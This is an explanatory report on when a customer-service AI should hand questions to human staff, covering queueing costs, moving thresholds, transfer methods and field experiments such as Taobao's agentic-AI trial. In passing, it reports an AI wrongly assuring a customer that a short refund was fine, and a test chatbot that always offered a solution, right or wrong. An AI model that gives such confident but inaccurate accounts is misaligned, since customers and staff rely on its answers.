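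If the forum lists unanswered threads for volunteers, a wrong reply from the AI also hides the question from them by taking the thread off that list. The shop should therefore keep the thread listed until the asker confirms that the problem is solved or a person has checked the answer.

To keep questions from being forgotten, the shop can use code to start a timer on every thread the AI leaves alone. If no customer replies before the time runs out, the code opens a ticket and assigns it to a named staff member. Reports of danger should skip the timer. At $5 each, the 84 tickets would cost $420 a day, and staff would need time to answer them.

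## Handoff when staff time is limited

Tickets from the forum join a queue that the shop may already be unable to clear. At the private threshold of 0.90, the AI defers 2,000 questions a day. If each question takes ten minutes, one person can handle 60 in a ten-hour shift. Forty people can therefore handle 2,400 a day, but thirty can handle only 1,800, so 200 questions a day pile up. After nine days the backlog equals a full day's work for the thirty, even though each handoff, considered alone, is worth its $5.

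With thirty people, the AI has to take 200 questions from the 80% band. This lowers the threshold to 0.80, as it did when staff could handle only 1,500 questions a day. The shortage costs the shop $1,000 a day, so one more staff slot would be worth $5 on top of wages.

The forum rule would send far more questions to staff. With 200 other readers per question, they would receive 7,000 a day, enough work for 117 people. If the shop has only forty, they would do best to take the two lowest bands and 400 questions from the 92% band. A public answer in that band loses $44 on average and a handoff costs $10.50, so each additional handoff saves $33.50. One more employee would save about $2,000 a day after wages.

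Staff can handle more questions by reviewing AI drafts than by writing every reply themselves. With the review times assumed for triage, approving or replacing a draft in the 80% band takes 4.6 minutes on average instead of ten. Thirty people could review drafts for that whole band, write their own replies for the 50% band, and check about 930 drafts from the 92% band. The daily cost would be about $22,000, compared with $25,000 if the AI answers 200 questions alone. But this plan uses every minute of the staff's time, so customers would wait a long time.

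### Why waits grow before staff are fully busy

Customers arrive at uneven intervals, and some questions take longer than others. Three people who write at once don't have to wait if half the staff are idle, but if almost everyone is busy, all three wait, and more customers join the queue before the staff catch up. Idle time earlier in the day doesn't shorten that queue.

When one person handles questions that arrive at random, a standard formula gives the average wait as the handling time multiplied by the share of her day she is busy and divided by the share she is idle. With ten-minute questions, the average wait is 10 minutes if she is busy half the time, 90 minutes at 90%, and more than 16 hours at 99%.

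Waits are much shorter when a team shares one queue, because whoever finishes first takes the next customer. The table shows average waits for 2,000 questions a day, assuming the questions arrive at a steady average rate and nobody gives up.

| Staff | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 83% | 17 seconds |
| 38 | 88% | 43 seconds |
| 36 | 93% | 2 minutes |
| 35 | 95% | 4 minutes |
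| 34 | 98% | 13 minutes |
| 33 | 100% | Keeps growing, by 20 questions a day |

In practice, questions arrive faster at some times of day than at others. Suppose the forty staff receive 300 questions an hour for two hours around lunchtime and 175 an hour for the rest of the day. The day's total is still 2,000, but staff can handle only 240 an hour. By the end of the rush, 120 customers are waiting. The last of them will wait half an hour, and the queue will take nearly two more hours to clear.

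A question handed off at the start of that rush takes 15 seconds of the whole team's time, so each of the roughly 920 customers who arrive before the queue clears waits 15 seconds longer, a total of 3.8 hours. If an hour of a customer's time costs the shop $3 in goodwill (another invented figure), the handoff costs about $16.50 in total, and the threshold falls to 0.67. The same handoff at the end of the rush delays only about 320 people, costs $9 and gives a threshold of 0.82.

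So handoffs add the most waiting time when the rush has just begun and the queue is still short. A rule that reacts only to queue length would lower the threshold too late. If the shop knows when its rush comes, the AI should start answering some of the questions in the 80% band when the rush begins. It doesn't need to take them all, because each question it answers shortens the rush and reduces the wait caused by the next handoff.

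### Thresholds that move with the queue

A fixed threshold also wastes staff time in quiet hours. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this problem on social media, where Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in spring 2023. Platforms typically remove posts that software scores as clearly harmful, keep those it scores as clearly harmless, and send posts between the two fixed cutoffs to reviewers. Too many posts fall between the cutoffs on busy days, so reviews come late. When volume is low, reviewers have time to catch errors outside the cutoffs but are not sent those posts.

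Lykouris and Weng's rule instead sends a post to human review only if the expected loss from deciding without a person, multiplied by a weight, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. They prove that this works much better than AI alone or people alone when posts stay in view for a long time, even if arrivals and staffing fluctuate.

The shop can use its quiet hours the same way. If it pays forty people whether or not questions arrive, using a spare slot costs nothing extra. Giving staff 200 questions a day from the 92% band would avoid an expected loss of $4 per question, or $800 a day, and keep the average wait under two minutes. Filling all 400 spare slots would avoid twice as much loss but leave no slack for busy moments.

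Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive the moving threshold exactly for an AI with a limited queue of experts behind it. The formula is the usual one, except that the penalty for a handoff also includes the expected extra waiting, now and later. In their experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 for each round a question waited in the queue. Including the waiting penalty lowers the threshold from 0.75 to at most about 0.69, even when the queue is empty, and the threshold falls further as the queue grows.

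Their system also has to estimate how accurate the AI is, using only the questions that experts review. Experts will notice if the AI gets the first few questions of some kind wrong and then improves, but if it gets them right by luck, the system may stop sending such questions to experts and never correct its overestimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore use deliberately low estimates of accuracy until enough reviews come back, which sends more questions to experts early on.

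They tested this with small Qwen models on mathematics and medical questions, using a simulated expert who was always right. On the medical questions, agreement among 20 samples was a poor guide to accuracy. A rule that used agreement as the confidence score without correction had 20 to 65 times as much excess cost as the best version that learned from reviews. Agreement was a better guide on the mathematics questions, and the uncorrected rule was competitive there. Confidence scores therefore still need to be checked when the handoff threshold moves with the queue.

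The AI can also become less accurate while staff are busy. In *Operating Imperfect AI*, Wang and Rachev (2026) point out that this makes each AI answer riskier, which favors more handoffs, but that the extra handoffs make staff time scarcer. They prove that the system should send more questions to people as long as the added risk outweighs the added scarcity, which they assume is typical when errors have very serious consequences.

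Both effects appear in the earlier example of the outdated returns articles, which cut accuracy in the 96.5% band to 85%. Once the shop notices the drop, a 0.90 threshold would send 5,000 questions a day to forty staff who can handle 2,400. Their best option is to take the two lowest bands and 400 questions from the band that dropped to 85%, which implies a threshold of 0.85. Staff receive more questions than before, even though the threshold is lower.

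### Which questions to automate

The calculations so far give every handoff ten minutes. Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026), in *Learning When to Automate*, let handling times differ. In their model, one question arrives in each time slot and belongs to one of several types. A chatbot working at full effort resolves a question of a given type with probability p. A single human agent, working on that type, finishes a question in any one slot with probability μ, so each takes her 1/μ slots on average. The company knows neither number at the start. If λ is the type's share of arrivals, the agent can keep up only if

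Σ λ(1 − p)/μ ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all types. Each term is the share of the agent's time that one type needs when the chatbot attempts every question first.

In the paper's main simulation, which has five types, the terms add up to 0.68. Without the chatbot they would add up to 2.52, so the agent would need two and a half times as many hours as she has. One type takes 19% of her time even though the chatbot resolves 82% of those cases. Another takes 20%, and the chatbot resolves only 25% of those. Because the first type is more common and each case takes her longer, raising the chatbot's success rate by ten points on that type would free four times as much of her time as the same improvement on the second.

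The chatbot costs money to run in this model, so the policy uses it only when the queue justifies the expense. For each new question, the policy multiplies the number of waiting questions of the same type by the chatbot's estimated success rate and by a weight for how important it is to finish questions of that type. If the product reaches a set level, V, the chatbot tries the question. Otherwise, the question goes straight to the agent's queue. The agent works on the type with the highest product of queue length, weight and estimated speed. The policy uses optimistic estimates for types it has seen little of, so it tries them and learns.

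Montanari and colleagues prove that, if there is some spare capacity, the policy's average extra cost per question over a policy that knew all the rates from the start shrinks toward zero. They also prove that the backlog grows more slowly than the number of questions, which is a much weaker guarantee than short waits. For a run of 10,000 questions, their theorem sets V at 100. With the weight and success rate of the third type in the simulation, the chatbot would then stay off until 99 questions of that type were waiting.

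The shop's costs also differ from the model's. An AI reply costs cents and a handoff costs $5, so the shop would want the AI on much sooner. More importantly, every chatbot failure in the model goes to the agent. The model leaves out wrong answers that customers believe, so the shop would have to add the cost of those errors before using the policy. The only evidence that the policy works in practice comes from simulations with made-up rates. Two of the three policies it beat didn't take the queue into account when assigning the agent's time, so better scheduling may explain part of its advantage.

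The model's prices for staff time are still useful. When the agent's time is the bottleneck, the price of one more unresolved question is proportional to how long it takes her. For the shop with thirty people, the price of $5 per ten-minute slot adds 50 cents a minute to wages of 50 cents a minute, so a two-minute question costs $2 to hand off and a 30-minute one costs $30. If an error costs $50 in both cases, the threshold is 0.96 for the short question and 0.40 for the long one. The AI should therefore take over the slow questions first, unless they are slow because mistakes in them are expensive, as with a disputed injury claim.

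### Warm and cold transfers

The way staff transfer customers to one another also affects how many customers they can help. *Customer Service Operations* models a first-line agent who tries a list of fixes in order. After each failure, the agent can try the next fix or transfer the customer to an expert. In a warm transfer, the agent waits with the customer until an expert is free, introduces them and explains the problem. In a cold transfer, the agent puts the customer in the expert's queue and leaves. This frees the agent immediately, but the expert spends longer on the case.

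Whether a warm or cold transfer is better depends on congestion. Suppose an introduction takes the agent three minutes and saves the expert five, and both earn 50 cents a minute. If an expert is free, a warm transfer costs $1.50 and saves $2.50. If the agent first has to wait five minutes for an expert, the warm transfer costs $4, so a cold transfer is better. If other customers are waiting and the agent's time is worth $1 a minute, the introduction alone costs $3, so a cold transfer is also better.

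Simple rules are close to optimal in this model. In more than 95% of the randomly generated cases, the best policy was to transfer after a set number of failed fixes. The researchers also tested a version with a six-place waiting room, only cold transfers, and at most two attempted fixes. In that version, transferring after the first failed fix whenever the room was at least half full earned nearly as much as the best policy at every level of demand. This result uses one set of costs and handling times, so "half full" is a starting point for managers.

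People seem able to follow rules like this. In experiments reported in *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2023), participants responded to information about congestion without systematic bias. But when they faced a financial penalty for transferring customers, they transferred fewer than the penalty justified. The shop should therefore show its staff the queue and avoid fining them for transfers.

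Customers prefer warm transfers to cold ones. For *Operational Strategies for Customer Service*, Dada, Hathaway and Kagan surveyed 202 people in the US in July 2023, and 72% chose the warm transfer. On average they rated warm transfers 3.80 out of 5 and cold ones 2.53, though some were only imagining the experience. The cold transfer was also described as requiring them to explain the problem again, which probably made it less appealing. The question was about transfers between people, so the result doesn't show how customers feel about a handoff from an AI.

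The model assumes that a chatbot can only make cold transfers. This no longer holds for systems like Wu and colleagues', which give staff the conversation and the relevant articles. The case for cold transfers also depends on the agent's time being valuable, but an AI's time costs almost nothing. It can stay in the chat, summarize the problem and collect missing details until someone arrives. The shop's AI should therefore make every handoff warm. The model also has the chatbot try every fix it knows before transferring, because its time costs so little, but the shop should limit the number of attempts because each one takes up the customer's time.

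Adding a chatbot can also improve human service. In one numerical example from *Customer Service Operations*, a company without a chatbot earns the most with three agents who make a cold transfer after the first failed fix. Once a chatbot resolves about 30% of the requests it receives, the company earns the most with two agents who keep each customer until the problem is solved. Profit rises from 1.70 to 2.82 per period.

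This improvement could easily be lost, because a company can use the staff time a chatbot frees to cut its payroll instead of improving the work. If the company cut staff after adding the chatbot but kept cold transfers, it would still earn 2.76, only 2% less than under the best plan. When wages were higher, the best plan was either cold transfers by a single agent or no first-line agents at all.

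### Nights and surges

Suppose 400 of the shop's 2,000 daily handoffs arrive at night, when no staff are working. In the morning, the forty staff face those 400 questions plus 160 new ones an hour. If they answer in order of arrival, the queue lasts five hours.

The shop could promise overnight customers a reply that afternoon and serve live customers first. Staff can handle 80 more questions an hour than arrive during the day, so they would still finish all 400, and daytime customers would hardly wait. The overnight customers would wait longer, but they could do something else in the meantime.

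Customers don't always trust such promises. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Don't call us* describes a study of a US bank's call center in which only 37% of callers who were offered a callback accepted it. Some doubted that the call would come, and others thought they would lose their place in line. Yet the researchers estimated that a minute on hold caused three to six times as much discomfort as a minute waiting for a callback. Guaranteeing a time or a place in line cut the average time on hold by up to 71%. About 90% of those who accepted a callback answered it. The shop should therefore promise a specific time and try again if the customer doesn't pick up.

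Callbacks move work to a quieter hour but barely reduce it. At the bank, using them during temporary congestion cut time on hold by up to 86% but raised the number of customers served by at most 2.1%. With forty staff, callbacks would help the shop handle lunchtime. With thirty, the list of promised calls would grow by 200 a day until the shop began to miss some of them.

A partial answer from the AI can reduce the work left for staff. For the cracked kettle, the AI can confirm the order, ask for a photo and explain that a person will decide on the refund by a stated time. If this cut the average handling time from ten minutes to eight, thirty people could handle 2,250 questions a day, and the 2,000 handoffs would take up 89% of their time. The AI should not guess about the refund, because a customer may treat the guess as a decision and stop waiting for the real one.

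The third option is to have the AI answer questions it would normally defer. This makes sense at night if the shop can't schedule replies for the afternoon. An overnight question that staff answer first thing in the morning delays about 800 daytime customers by 15 seconds each, which costs $10 at $3 per hour of waiting. If the customer's own wait costs $2, the handoff costs $17 in all. The AI should answer the 80% band overnight, at an expected loss of $10 per question, and still defer the 50% band, where the expected loss is $25. With afternoon replies, the $10 cost of delaying others largely disappears, and the AI can go back to deferring both bands.

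### Questions whose bar should never drop

For the most serious questions, a modest price on staff time barely lowers the cost rule's threshold. A wrong answer about the damaged heater costs $5,000, so a $5 price on staff time moves the threshold only from 0.999 to 0.998. In an extreme surge, the price could reach $200 and the threshold would fall to 0.96, but the shop should not use that lower threshold.

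One reason is that the shop can't measure accuracy well enough to use such a threshold. Confirming 99.9% accuracy on dangerous products with 95% confidence would require checking about 3,000 answers and finding no errors. Surges also tend to come when the AI is least reliable. A product recall or a broken payment system brings many messages about a problem the help articles don't cover yet, so the queue and the error rate rise together.

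The fixed group should include reports of danger or injury, fraud in progress, and customers who have asked twice for a person. It should also include cases where the law requires a person and actions above the AI's authority, since a long queue is no reason to let the AI approve larger refunds.

This group has to stay small enough for staff to handle. Wang and Rachev prove that if the questions that must go to people exceed staff capacity on average, every rule either breaks the safety standard or lets the queue grow without limit. The only remedies are more staff or fewer such questions. The shop could easily exceed its staff's capacity, because its 0.1% cutoff for dangerous products puts many harmless messages about heaters in this group. After telling the customer to unplug the heater, the AI can narrow the group by asking whether it is hot, smoking or sparking.

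Suppose 500 messages a day remain. A separate team of nine could answer them, but the team would be busy 93% of the time, and customers would wait 11 minutes on average. If the messages went to the front of the queue for all forty staff instead, the average wait would be about four seconds.

At night, the shop needs people on duty for this group even if everything else can wait. If 100 of the 500 messages arrive during the 14 hours when the shop is closed, two people could answer them after an average wait of five to six minutes. Their wages would come to $840 a night, which is worth paying if it prevents one $5,000 loss about every six nights.

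## What happens after a person takes over

In the cost calculations so far, a handoff has the same cost and the same result whether the AI passes the question on immediately or after three failed attempts. But a customer who has just struggled with an AI may be angrier, less trusting and less willing to explain the problem again. If staff do worse with her than they would have done at the start, a late handoff costs more than the $5 of staff time, and the AI should hand off sooner.

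### The Taobao experiment

The most detailed evidence comes from Taobao, a shopping site owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. In May 2024, Alibaba introduced an AI agent on the site that could identify a customer's problem, ask follow-up questions and carry out the standard procedure for solving it. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports on the company's test of the agent that August. Alibaba let the agent handle only standardized problems, which made up 5.8% of the chats in the study.

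The company randomly assigned 647 customer service workers to two groups. For 17 days, 302 of them supervised the AI in the eligible chats and handled all their other chats themselves. The other 345 handled every chat themselves. The researchers used 680,676 chats to compare how each group's results changed from the two weeks before. The table shows the effect of working with the AI.

| | AI-eligible chats | Other chats | All chats |
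|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | −15.5% | −1.8% | −3.1% |
| Recontact within seven days | +2.3 points | +0.2 points | +0.3 points |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | −0.412 | +0.091 | +0.055 |

The paper reports that AI-eligible chats were 16.8% shorter, but that figure is a difference in logarithms, which corresponds to a 15.5% fall in duration. The changes in recontact and in the overall rating are not statistically significant. Customers rated only 17% of the chats, and this share was similar in both groups.

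The researchers conclude that the AI had little effect on whether customers' problems were solved. The evidence from AI-eligible chats is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because it is compatible with anything from a slight fall in recontact to a rise of about five points. When the researchers repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. So the AI may have left somewhat more problems unsolved.

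Ratings rose in the other chats even though the AI took no part in them. There were so many of those chats that their small gain outweighed the large loss in the AI's own chats. If both effects stayed the same size as the AI took on more work, the average rating would fall below its level without the AI once AI-eligible chats passed about 18% of the total. A company that expanded such a system because its average rating had held up could therefore see that average fall.

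### Results by type of takeover

Workers took over 65% of the chats the AI began. In most of these, a monitoring algorithm had alerted the worker, either because the request went beyond the AI's abilities (a technical escalation) or because the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful (an emotional escalation). In others, the worker stepped in before any alert. The table compares 11,069 supervised chats with similar chats that a worker handled from the start.

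| Reason for the takeover | Chats | Duration | Recontact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alert | 4,879 (44.1%) | +21% | +0.4 points | −0.007 |
| Emotional alert | 954 (8.6%) | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker's own decision | 1,362 (12.3%) | +10% | −3.2 points | −0.524 |
| No takeover | 3,874 (35.0%) | −48% | −0.6 points | −0.858 |

The durations are again converted from logarithms, which changes the last row most, where the paper gives 64.6%. After a technical alert, recontact and ratings did not differ detectably from those of chats handled by a person throughout. Staff made up for the AI's failure, but the customer spent about a fifth more time. After an emotional alert, duration, recontact and ratings all got worse. When workers stepped in on their own, ratings fell less and recontact may have improved, though that improvement is only weakly significant.

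Chats that the AI finished alone were short, and customers were no more likely to contact support again, but ratings fell almost as much as in chats with an emotional alert. Chats finished by the AI were also four times as common as those with an emotional alert. Weighted by the number of chats, they account for about two-thirds of the overall fall in ratings, and emotional escalations for less than a fifth. Improving human takeovers would therefore fix only a small part of Taobao's ratings problem. The researchers think customers disliked how the AI communicated, since it apparently solved their problems as often as people did, but they didn't test this directly.

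Alibaba randomly assigned workers to groups, but it didn't randomize the reasons for takeovers, so these comparisons are less reliable than the overall results. The researchers matched each supervised chat with one from the other group that had a similar problem, customer and worker, and a first message of similar tone and urgency. They couldn't match the chats on what happened after that. Every emotional escalation involves a customer who seemed to become frustrated or suspicious during the chat, while the customer in the matching chat may have stayed calm. Some of the gap would therefore appear even if staff handled both customers equally well.

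This bias probably favors the AI in chats it finished alone, because that group excludes customers whose trouble was obvious enough for someone to step in. The group's low ratings are therefore stronger evidence against the AI than the table alone suggests. Workers may also have chosen chats they thought they could save, which would make their interventions look better.

The AI is more than two years old. A current model would probably need less technical help and communicate more naturally, so the shares in the table are a poor guide to newer systems. People's ability to calm a customer who is already angry has probably changed less.

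### Why late takeovers go badly

Emotional escalations tended to come late in the chat, after the customer's messages had become more negative. Technical escalations and workers' own interventions came much earlier. The researchers argue that when the algorithm misses early signs of frustration, the AI continues unproductive exchanges, and the worker who eventually takes over judges the chat beyond saving and tries less hard. They connect this to learned helplessness, in which people give up after learning that their actions make no difference.

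To test this account, the researchers measured what workers did after taking over. A language model scored the content of the workers' messages, and its scores matched those of human reviewers on 92% to 95% of a sample of 500 chats.

| After the takeover | Technical alert | Worker's own decision | Emotional alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reply time | 20.0 seconds | 18.7 seconds | 21.0 seconds |
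| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| Worker's share of all exchanges | 65% | 60% | 43% |
| Chats with proactive help | 58% | 57% | 44% |
| Effort to find information (1 to 3) | 1.57 | 1.60 | 1.47 |
| Quality of solution (1 to 3) | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.71 |
| Empathy (1 to 3) | 1.73 | 1.69 | 1.71 |

Most of these differences are small. The worker's share of exchanges differs a lot, but it is a poor measure of effort. The figures imply that customers had roughly seven exchanges with the AI before an emotional escalation and three before a technical one, so the worker's share would be lower in emotional escalations even if she tried equally hard in both.

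The gap in proactive help is more persuasive. Workers were less likely to explain or follow up without being asked, even though they showed as much empathy as in other chats. But these are raw averages, not matched comparisons, so the gap may partly reflect angry customers who left early or wanted something nobody could give them.

Pay may have contributed too. Alibaba paid workers for each chat and adjusted their pay for quality, but the paper describes the quality adjustment only for chats outside the AI's range. Workers who took over from the AI may therefore have earned the same however the chat went. If so, they had little financial reason to persist with a difficult customer, though this alone can't explain why emotional escalations went worse than technical ones. A company could change how it pays workers more easily than it could fix their feeling of helplessness.

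For the online shop, the risk of a bad takeover changes how long the AI should keep trying. Suppose the AI has suggested one fix for a coffee machine and it has failed. A second fix would work 30% of the time and save a $5 handoff, which is worth $1.50 on average. The other 70% of customers would still need a person. If each one who became angry cost the shop an extra $20 in staff time, repeat contacts and lost sales, the second attempt would be worthwhile only if it angered fewer than about 11% of the customers it failed to help. (These figures are invented.)

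This calculation uses the chance that the customer will become angry rather than signs that she already is, so a weak second suggestion can be a reason to hand off while she is still polite.

### Replying after a failed bot

Customers transferred after a bot fails may not believe they have reached a person. Zhang and Narayandas (2026), in *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, studied conversations at an American meal-delivery company in 2021. The company gave its human chat agents an AI tool that suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. Between January and September, it randomized when each agent got access. The data cover 256,934 conversations and, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, 138 agents.

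Agents replied 22% faster with the tool, and customers' tone at the end of the conversation improved by 0.45 points on a scale with a maximum of 2. But when the company's chatbot had already failed, very fast replies made customers suspect that they were still talking to a bot. The Harvard Business School AI Institute reports that longer delays in those conversations helped restore trust and improved customers' tone.

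The finding about delays is less certain than the one about the tool, because the company randomized access to the tool but not the speed of each reply. Agents who took longer may also have read the conversation more carefully or written better answers. Customers in 2021 were also used to much weaker chatbots, which may have made them quicker to distrust one.

The share of AI suggestions that agents copied word for word fell by 1.8 percentage points when the chatbot had just misunderstood the customer. The agents may have lost confidence in the AI, or avoided its wording because they expected the customer to dislike it. Zhang and Narayandas couldn't tell which. They suggest either slowing the AI's suggestions in such cases or telling customers that the AI only assists a human agent.

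Telling customers that a person has taken over is better for the shop than relying on a pause to signal it. A pause is weak evidence of a person because a company can program one into a bot, as CommsLayer did with its automatic replies on Facebook and Instagram. Staff who take a few extra seconds before their first reply can use them to read the conversation.

The finding at the meal-delivery company concerns how quickly an agent first replies after joining the chat, so it doesn't justify a longer queue. *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025) recommends giving customers faster access to a live agent after a chatbot fails.

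Reply speed and tone also matter less when the underlying problem remains. The AI tool sped up replies to customers with repeat complaints but barely improved their mood. One customer kept receiving the wrong deliveries because of a newly opened fulfillment center. The AI could identify the cause and the company could offer credit, but the customer objected that this was "not a solution". The shop should send a third complaint about the same delivery fault to someone who can fix it, even if another employee is free sooner.

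### What a transfer should pass on

A good transfer includes the customer's problem, the steps already tried and the reason for the handoff. The customer then doesn't have to explain the problem again, and staff don't repeat steps that failed. The reason for the handoff also helps the support team choose someone with the right skills or authority.

For the cracked kettle, the AI could write: "The lid is cracked, and a photo is attached. The return period ended last week, but the customer wants a refund. I have confirmed the order and explained the returns policy. An exception needs staff approval." The note should also include anything the AI has promised, such as a decision by four o'clock, because the customer will expect the shop to keep that promise.

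An example chat in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* shows how much a worker may have to repeat after a handoff. A customer paid 653 for a product but was refunded only 598. The AI replied that the refund had gone through and that there was no issue. The worker who took over asked the customer to wait and then to confirm the order number before she explained that the missing amount was a service fee, which she refunded. A note with the order number, the two amounts and the AI's failed explanation could have let her start by looking for the missing 55.

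The closest experimental evidence comes from another Taobao study, *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which examined chats that reached a person after a chatbot had failed to solve the problem. Alibaba randomly gave some staff an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of the chat. Staff could use, change or ignore both.

Staff with the assistant identified problems sooner, finished chats faster and received higher ratings. Customers wrote shorter messages and uploaded fewer pictures, which would make sense if they had less to explain. But they were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. Better information at the start seems to make a takeover quicker and more pleasant without solving more problems.

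With the assistant, ratings fell and recontact rose among the fifth of staff who had the highest ratings before the experiment. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted routines that already worked well. When these staff used it, they spent more time away from the chat and replied more slowly in the chat's later stages. Blind trust in the AI is an unlikely explanation, because they used its drafts less than their colleagues did and were more skeptical of them. The shop could allow for this by showing every employee a short note and hiding the proposed solution until someone asks for it.

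The experiment supports passing on a diagnosis, but it didn't test the value of listing failed steps or giving the reason for the handoff. The case for those two items is mainly common sense. Bain & Company's *When Bots Say No, Customers Don't Let Go* similarly recommends an AI copilot that helps the human agent catch up, but this is a consultancy's advice, not a test of what the copilot should provide.

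A note can also spread the AI's mistakes. If the AI failed because it misunderstood the problem, its summary will probably contain the same misunderstanding. Suppose notes save the shop's staff one minute on each of 2,000 daily handoffs, worth $1,000 a day. If each error costs $50, 20 extra wrong answers a day caused by the notes would cancel that saving, and that is only 1% of handoffs. Quoting the customer's words next to the AI's interpretation would be an easy safeguard, as would linking to the full conversation.

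### Specialist supervisors or mixed roles

An organization can assign some staff only to supervise the AI and take over its chats, or it can give everyone a mix of supervision and ordinary questions, as Taobao did. The Taobao researchers argue that specialists might notice frustration earlier and step in more willingly. Under Taobao's mixed arrangement, workers acted before the algorithm in only 19% of takeovers. But the experiment had no group of specialists, so it didn't test whether they would do better.

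Watching chats also costs money. Suppose one person can watch ten of the shop's AI chats at once and each lasts five minutes. She can then watch 120 an hour, at $0.25 each. Each mistake she catches by taking over saves the shop $45.

| AI accuracy in the band | Chats a day | Cost of watching | Errors made | Errors to catch to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 3,000 | $750 | 15 | 17 |
| 96.5% | 3,000 | $750 | 105 | 17 |
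| 92% | 2,000 | $500 | 160 | 12 |

Watching the 99.5% band would cost more than it saves even if the watcher caught all 15 of the AI's errors there. In the 92% band, watching pays for itself if the watcher catches at least 12 of the 160 errors. At the prices assumed for triage, having staff approve drafts in that band is still cheaper unless the watcher catches at least 46% of the errors. However, approval makes every customer in the band wait for a person, while watching delays only those whose chats need help.

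The main evidence for mixed roles is the rise in ratings for Taobao's other chats. The researchers attribute it to closer attention, because workers who had the AI's help switched away from these chats less often. The difference was small: they spent about six seconds less away per chat, compared with an average of 213 seconds. If only these chats counted toward the quality adjustment, workers may also have focused on them for the money. A company with a different pay scheme might not see the same benefit.

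Specialists may also lose touch with ordinary customer problems and burn out on difficult ones. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the Taobao researchers, warns in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that they would face "negative customer emotions all the time". She suggests giving them extra training, incentives and recognition.

How bad this would be for specialists depends on which chats they receive. Of the Taobao chats that a person took over, 68% followed a technical alert and 13% an emotional one. A specialist who received all of them would deal mostly with problems the AI couldn't handle rather than angry customers. A team that took only emotional escalations would have a much harder job.

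Mixed roles spread the strain but don't remove it, because the AI takes the easy questions away from everyone. Suppose 300 of the shop's 10,000 daily customers are angry. If people answered everything, each employee would meet about two of them in a shift. If the AI answered 8,000 questions and handed over all the angry customers, each of the forty staff would meet seven or eight. If a special team of five handled all the angry customers, each member would meet 60.

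AI can also make the work more pleasant. Futurum Group's *Study: Generative AI Is Most Helpful to Less-Skilled Contact Center Workers* describes earlier research in which an AI tool assisted human support agents. Agents who used the tool got better treatment from customers, and requests to speak to a manager fell by 25%. These agents led the conversation throughout, so the result doesn't show what happens when people take over a failed one.

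Staff who have AI for only part of their work may feel worse. Zhang and Narayandas, in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* (2025), analyzed daily mood reports from the meal-delivery company. AI suggestions improved the mood of agents who worked only in chat. Agents who also answered phone calls or emails, where they had no AI, reported a worse mood on average, and the drop came on days when they worked in those channels. The researchers think the tool raised agents' expectations, which made working without it more frustrating.

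This finding is a reason to give staff the same help in every channel, but not necessarily to separate their roles. It is also less certain than the tool's effect on replies, because the company randomized access to the AI but not the channels agents worked in.

The suggestions also made agents less likely to report being very happy. In interviews, agents described solving customers' problems as rewarding, and Zhang and Narayandas think the tool may have reduced that satisfaction. An AI that answers every easy question could have the same effect by leaving staff with fewer problems they can solve quickly.

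Having staff take short turns supervising the AI is worth trying before the shop sets up a permanent specialist team. Watching all the chats in the 92% band would take about 17 hours of staff time a day, or 25 minutes for each of the forty staff. They could give the AI's chats their full attention for that time, then return to their own customers. The shop could also limit how many angry customers each person receives in a shift, and give staff as much credit for a successful takeover as for a chat they handled from the start.

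## Customers' access to a person and liability for wrong answers

Customers, as well as the shop, influence which questions go to staff. Some ask for a person before the AI has tried anything, and others give up on the chat. Some governments are now requiring businesses to give customers access to a person, and a business may have to compensate a customer who relied on a wrong answer.

### Why people avoid a chatbot that would save them time

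In the experiments in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, participants chose between waiting in line for a person who always solved the problem and getting immediate service from a chatbot. If the chatbot failed, they then had to wait in line for a person.

Each participant made 33 choices about imaginary problems, with different waiting times and chatbot success rates. They then had to sit through the actual waits from three of those choices, picked at random, before collecting a fixed payment. Someone who only wanted to finish sooner would pick the chatbot half the time.

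The first experiment, with 597 participants in the final sample, tested three possible reasons for choosing the chatbot less often. One group chose between two unnamed channels, one with a single service stage and the other with two, and knew exactly what would happen in each. They chose the two-stage channel in only 4.47 of 11 cases when waits were short and 4.32 when waits were long, so the transfer alone lowered its share of choices by about ten percentage points.

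For another group, chance determined whether there was a second stage, as with a real chatbot. These participants chose that channel significantly less often. A third group faced the same odds but saw the names "Live Agent" and "Chatbot". The names reduced uptake by at most ten points, and the effect was statistically significant only when waits were long. In the researchers' statistical model, uncertainty had about four times the effect of the names.

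Dislike of algorithms explains only a small part of customers' reluctance to use chatbots. In preliminary tests where the chatbot and the person took equally long and were equally likely to succeed, participants split almost evenly between them. People also have reason to expect a chatbot to fail. Among 400 people who described a recent service episode, chatbots had solved 34% to 42% of the problems and live agents 79% to 87%. Better AI should reduce the reluctance by making transfers rarer.

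The experiments may understate how much people mind dealing with a machine. When research assistants played the live agents in a real chat, chatbot uptake fell by another seven points. The stages averaged only 20 or 40 seconds, and participants avoided the chatbot more when waits were longer. Participants also had less at stake than a customer with a missing refund.

### Which remedies worked

A second experiment tested two ways to make the chatbot more attractive, one of which was to have it admit when it couldn't solve a problem. Some participants dealt with this chatbot, and others with one that always suggested a solution, right or wrong. The chatbot that admitted failure gained five to ten points when waits were short and it was the faster choice, but the admission made no clear difference when waits were long.

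The other remedy was to show the average total time for each channel. This had no clear effect when waits were short, but it raised uptake by as much as 20 points when they were long.

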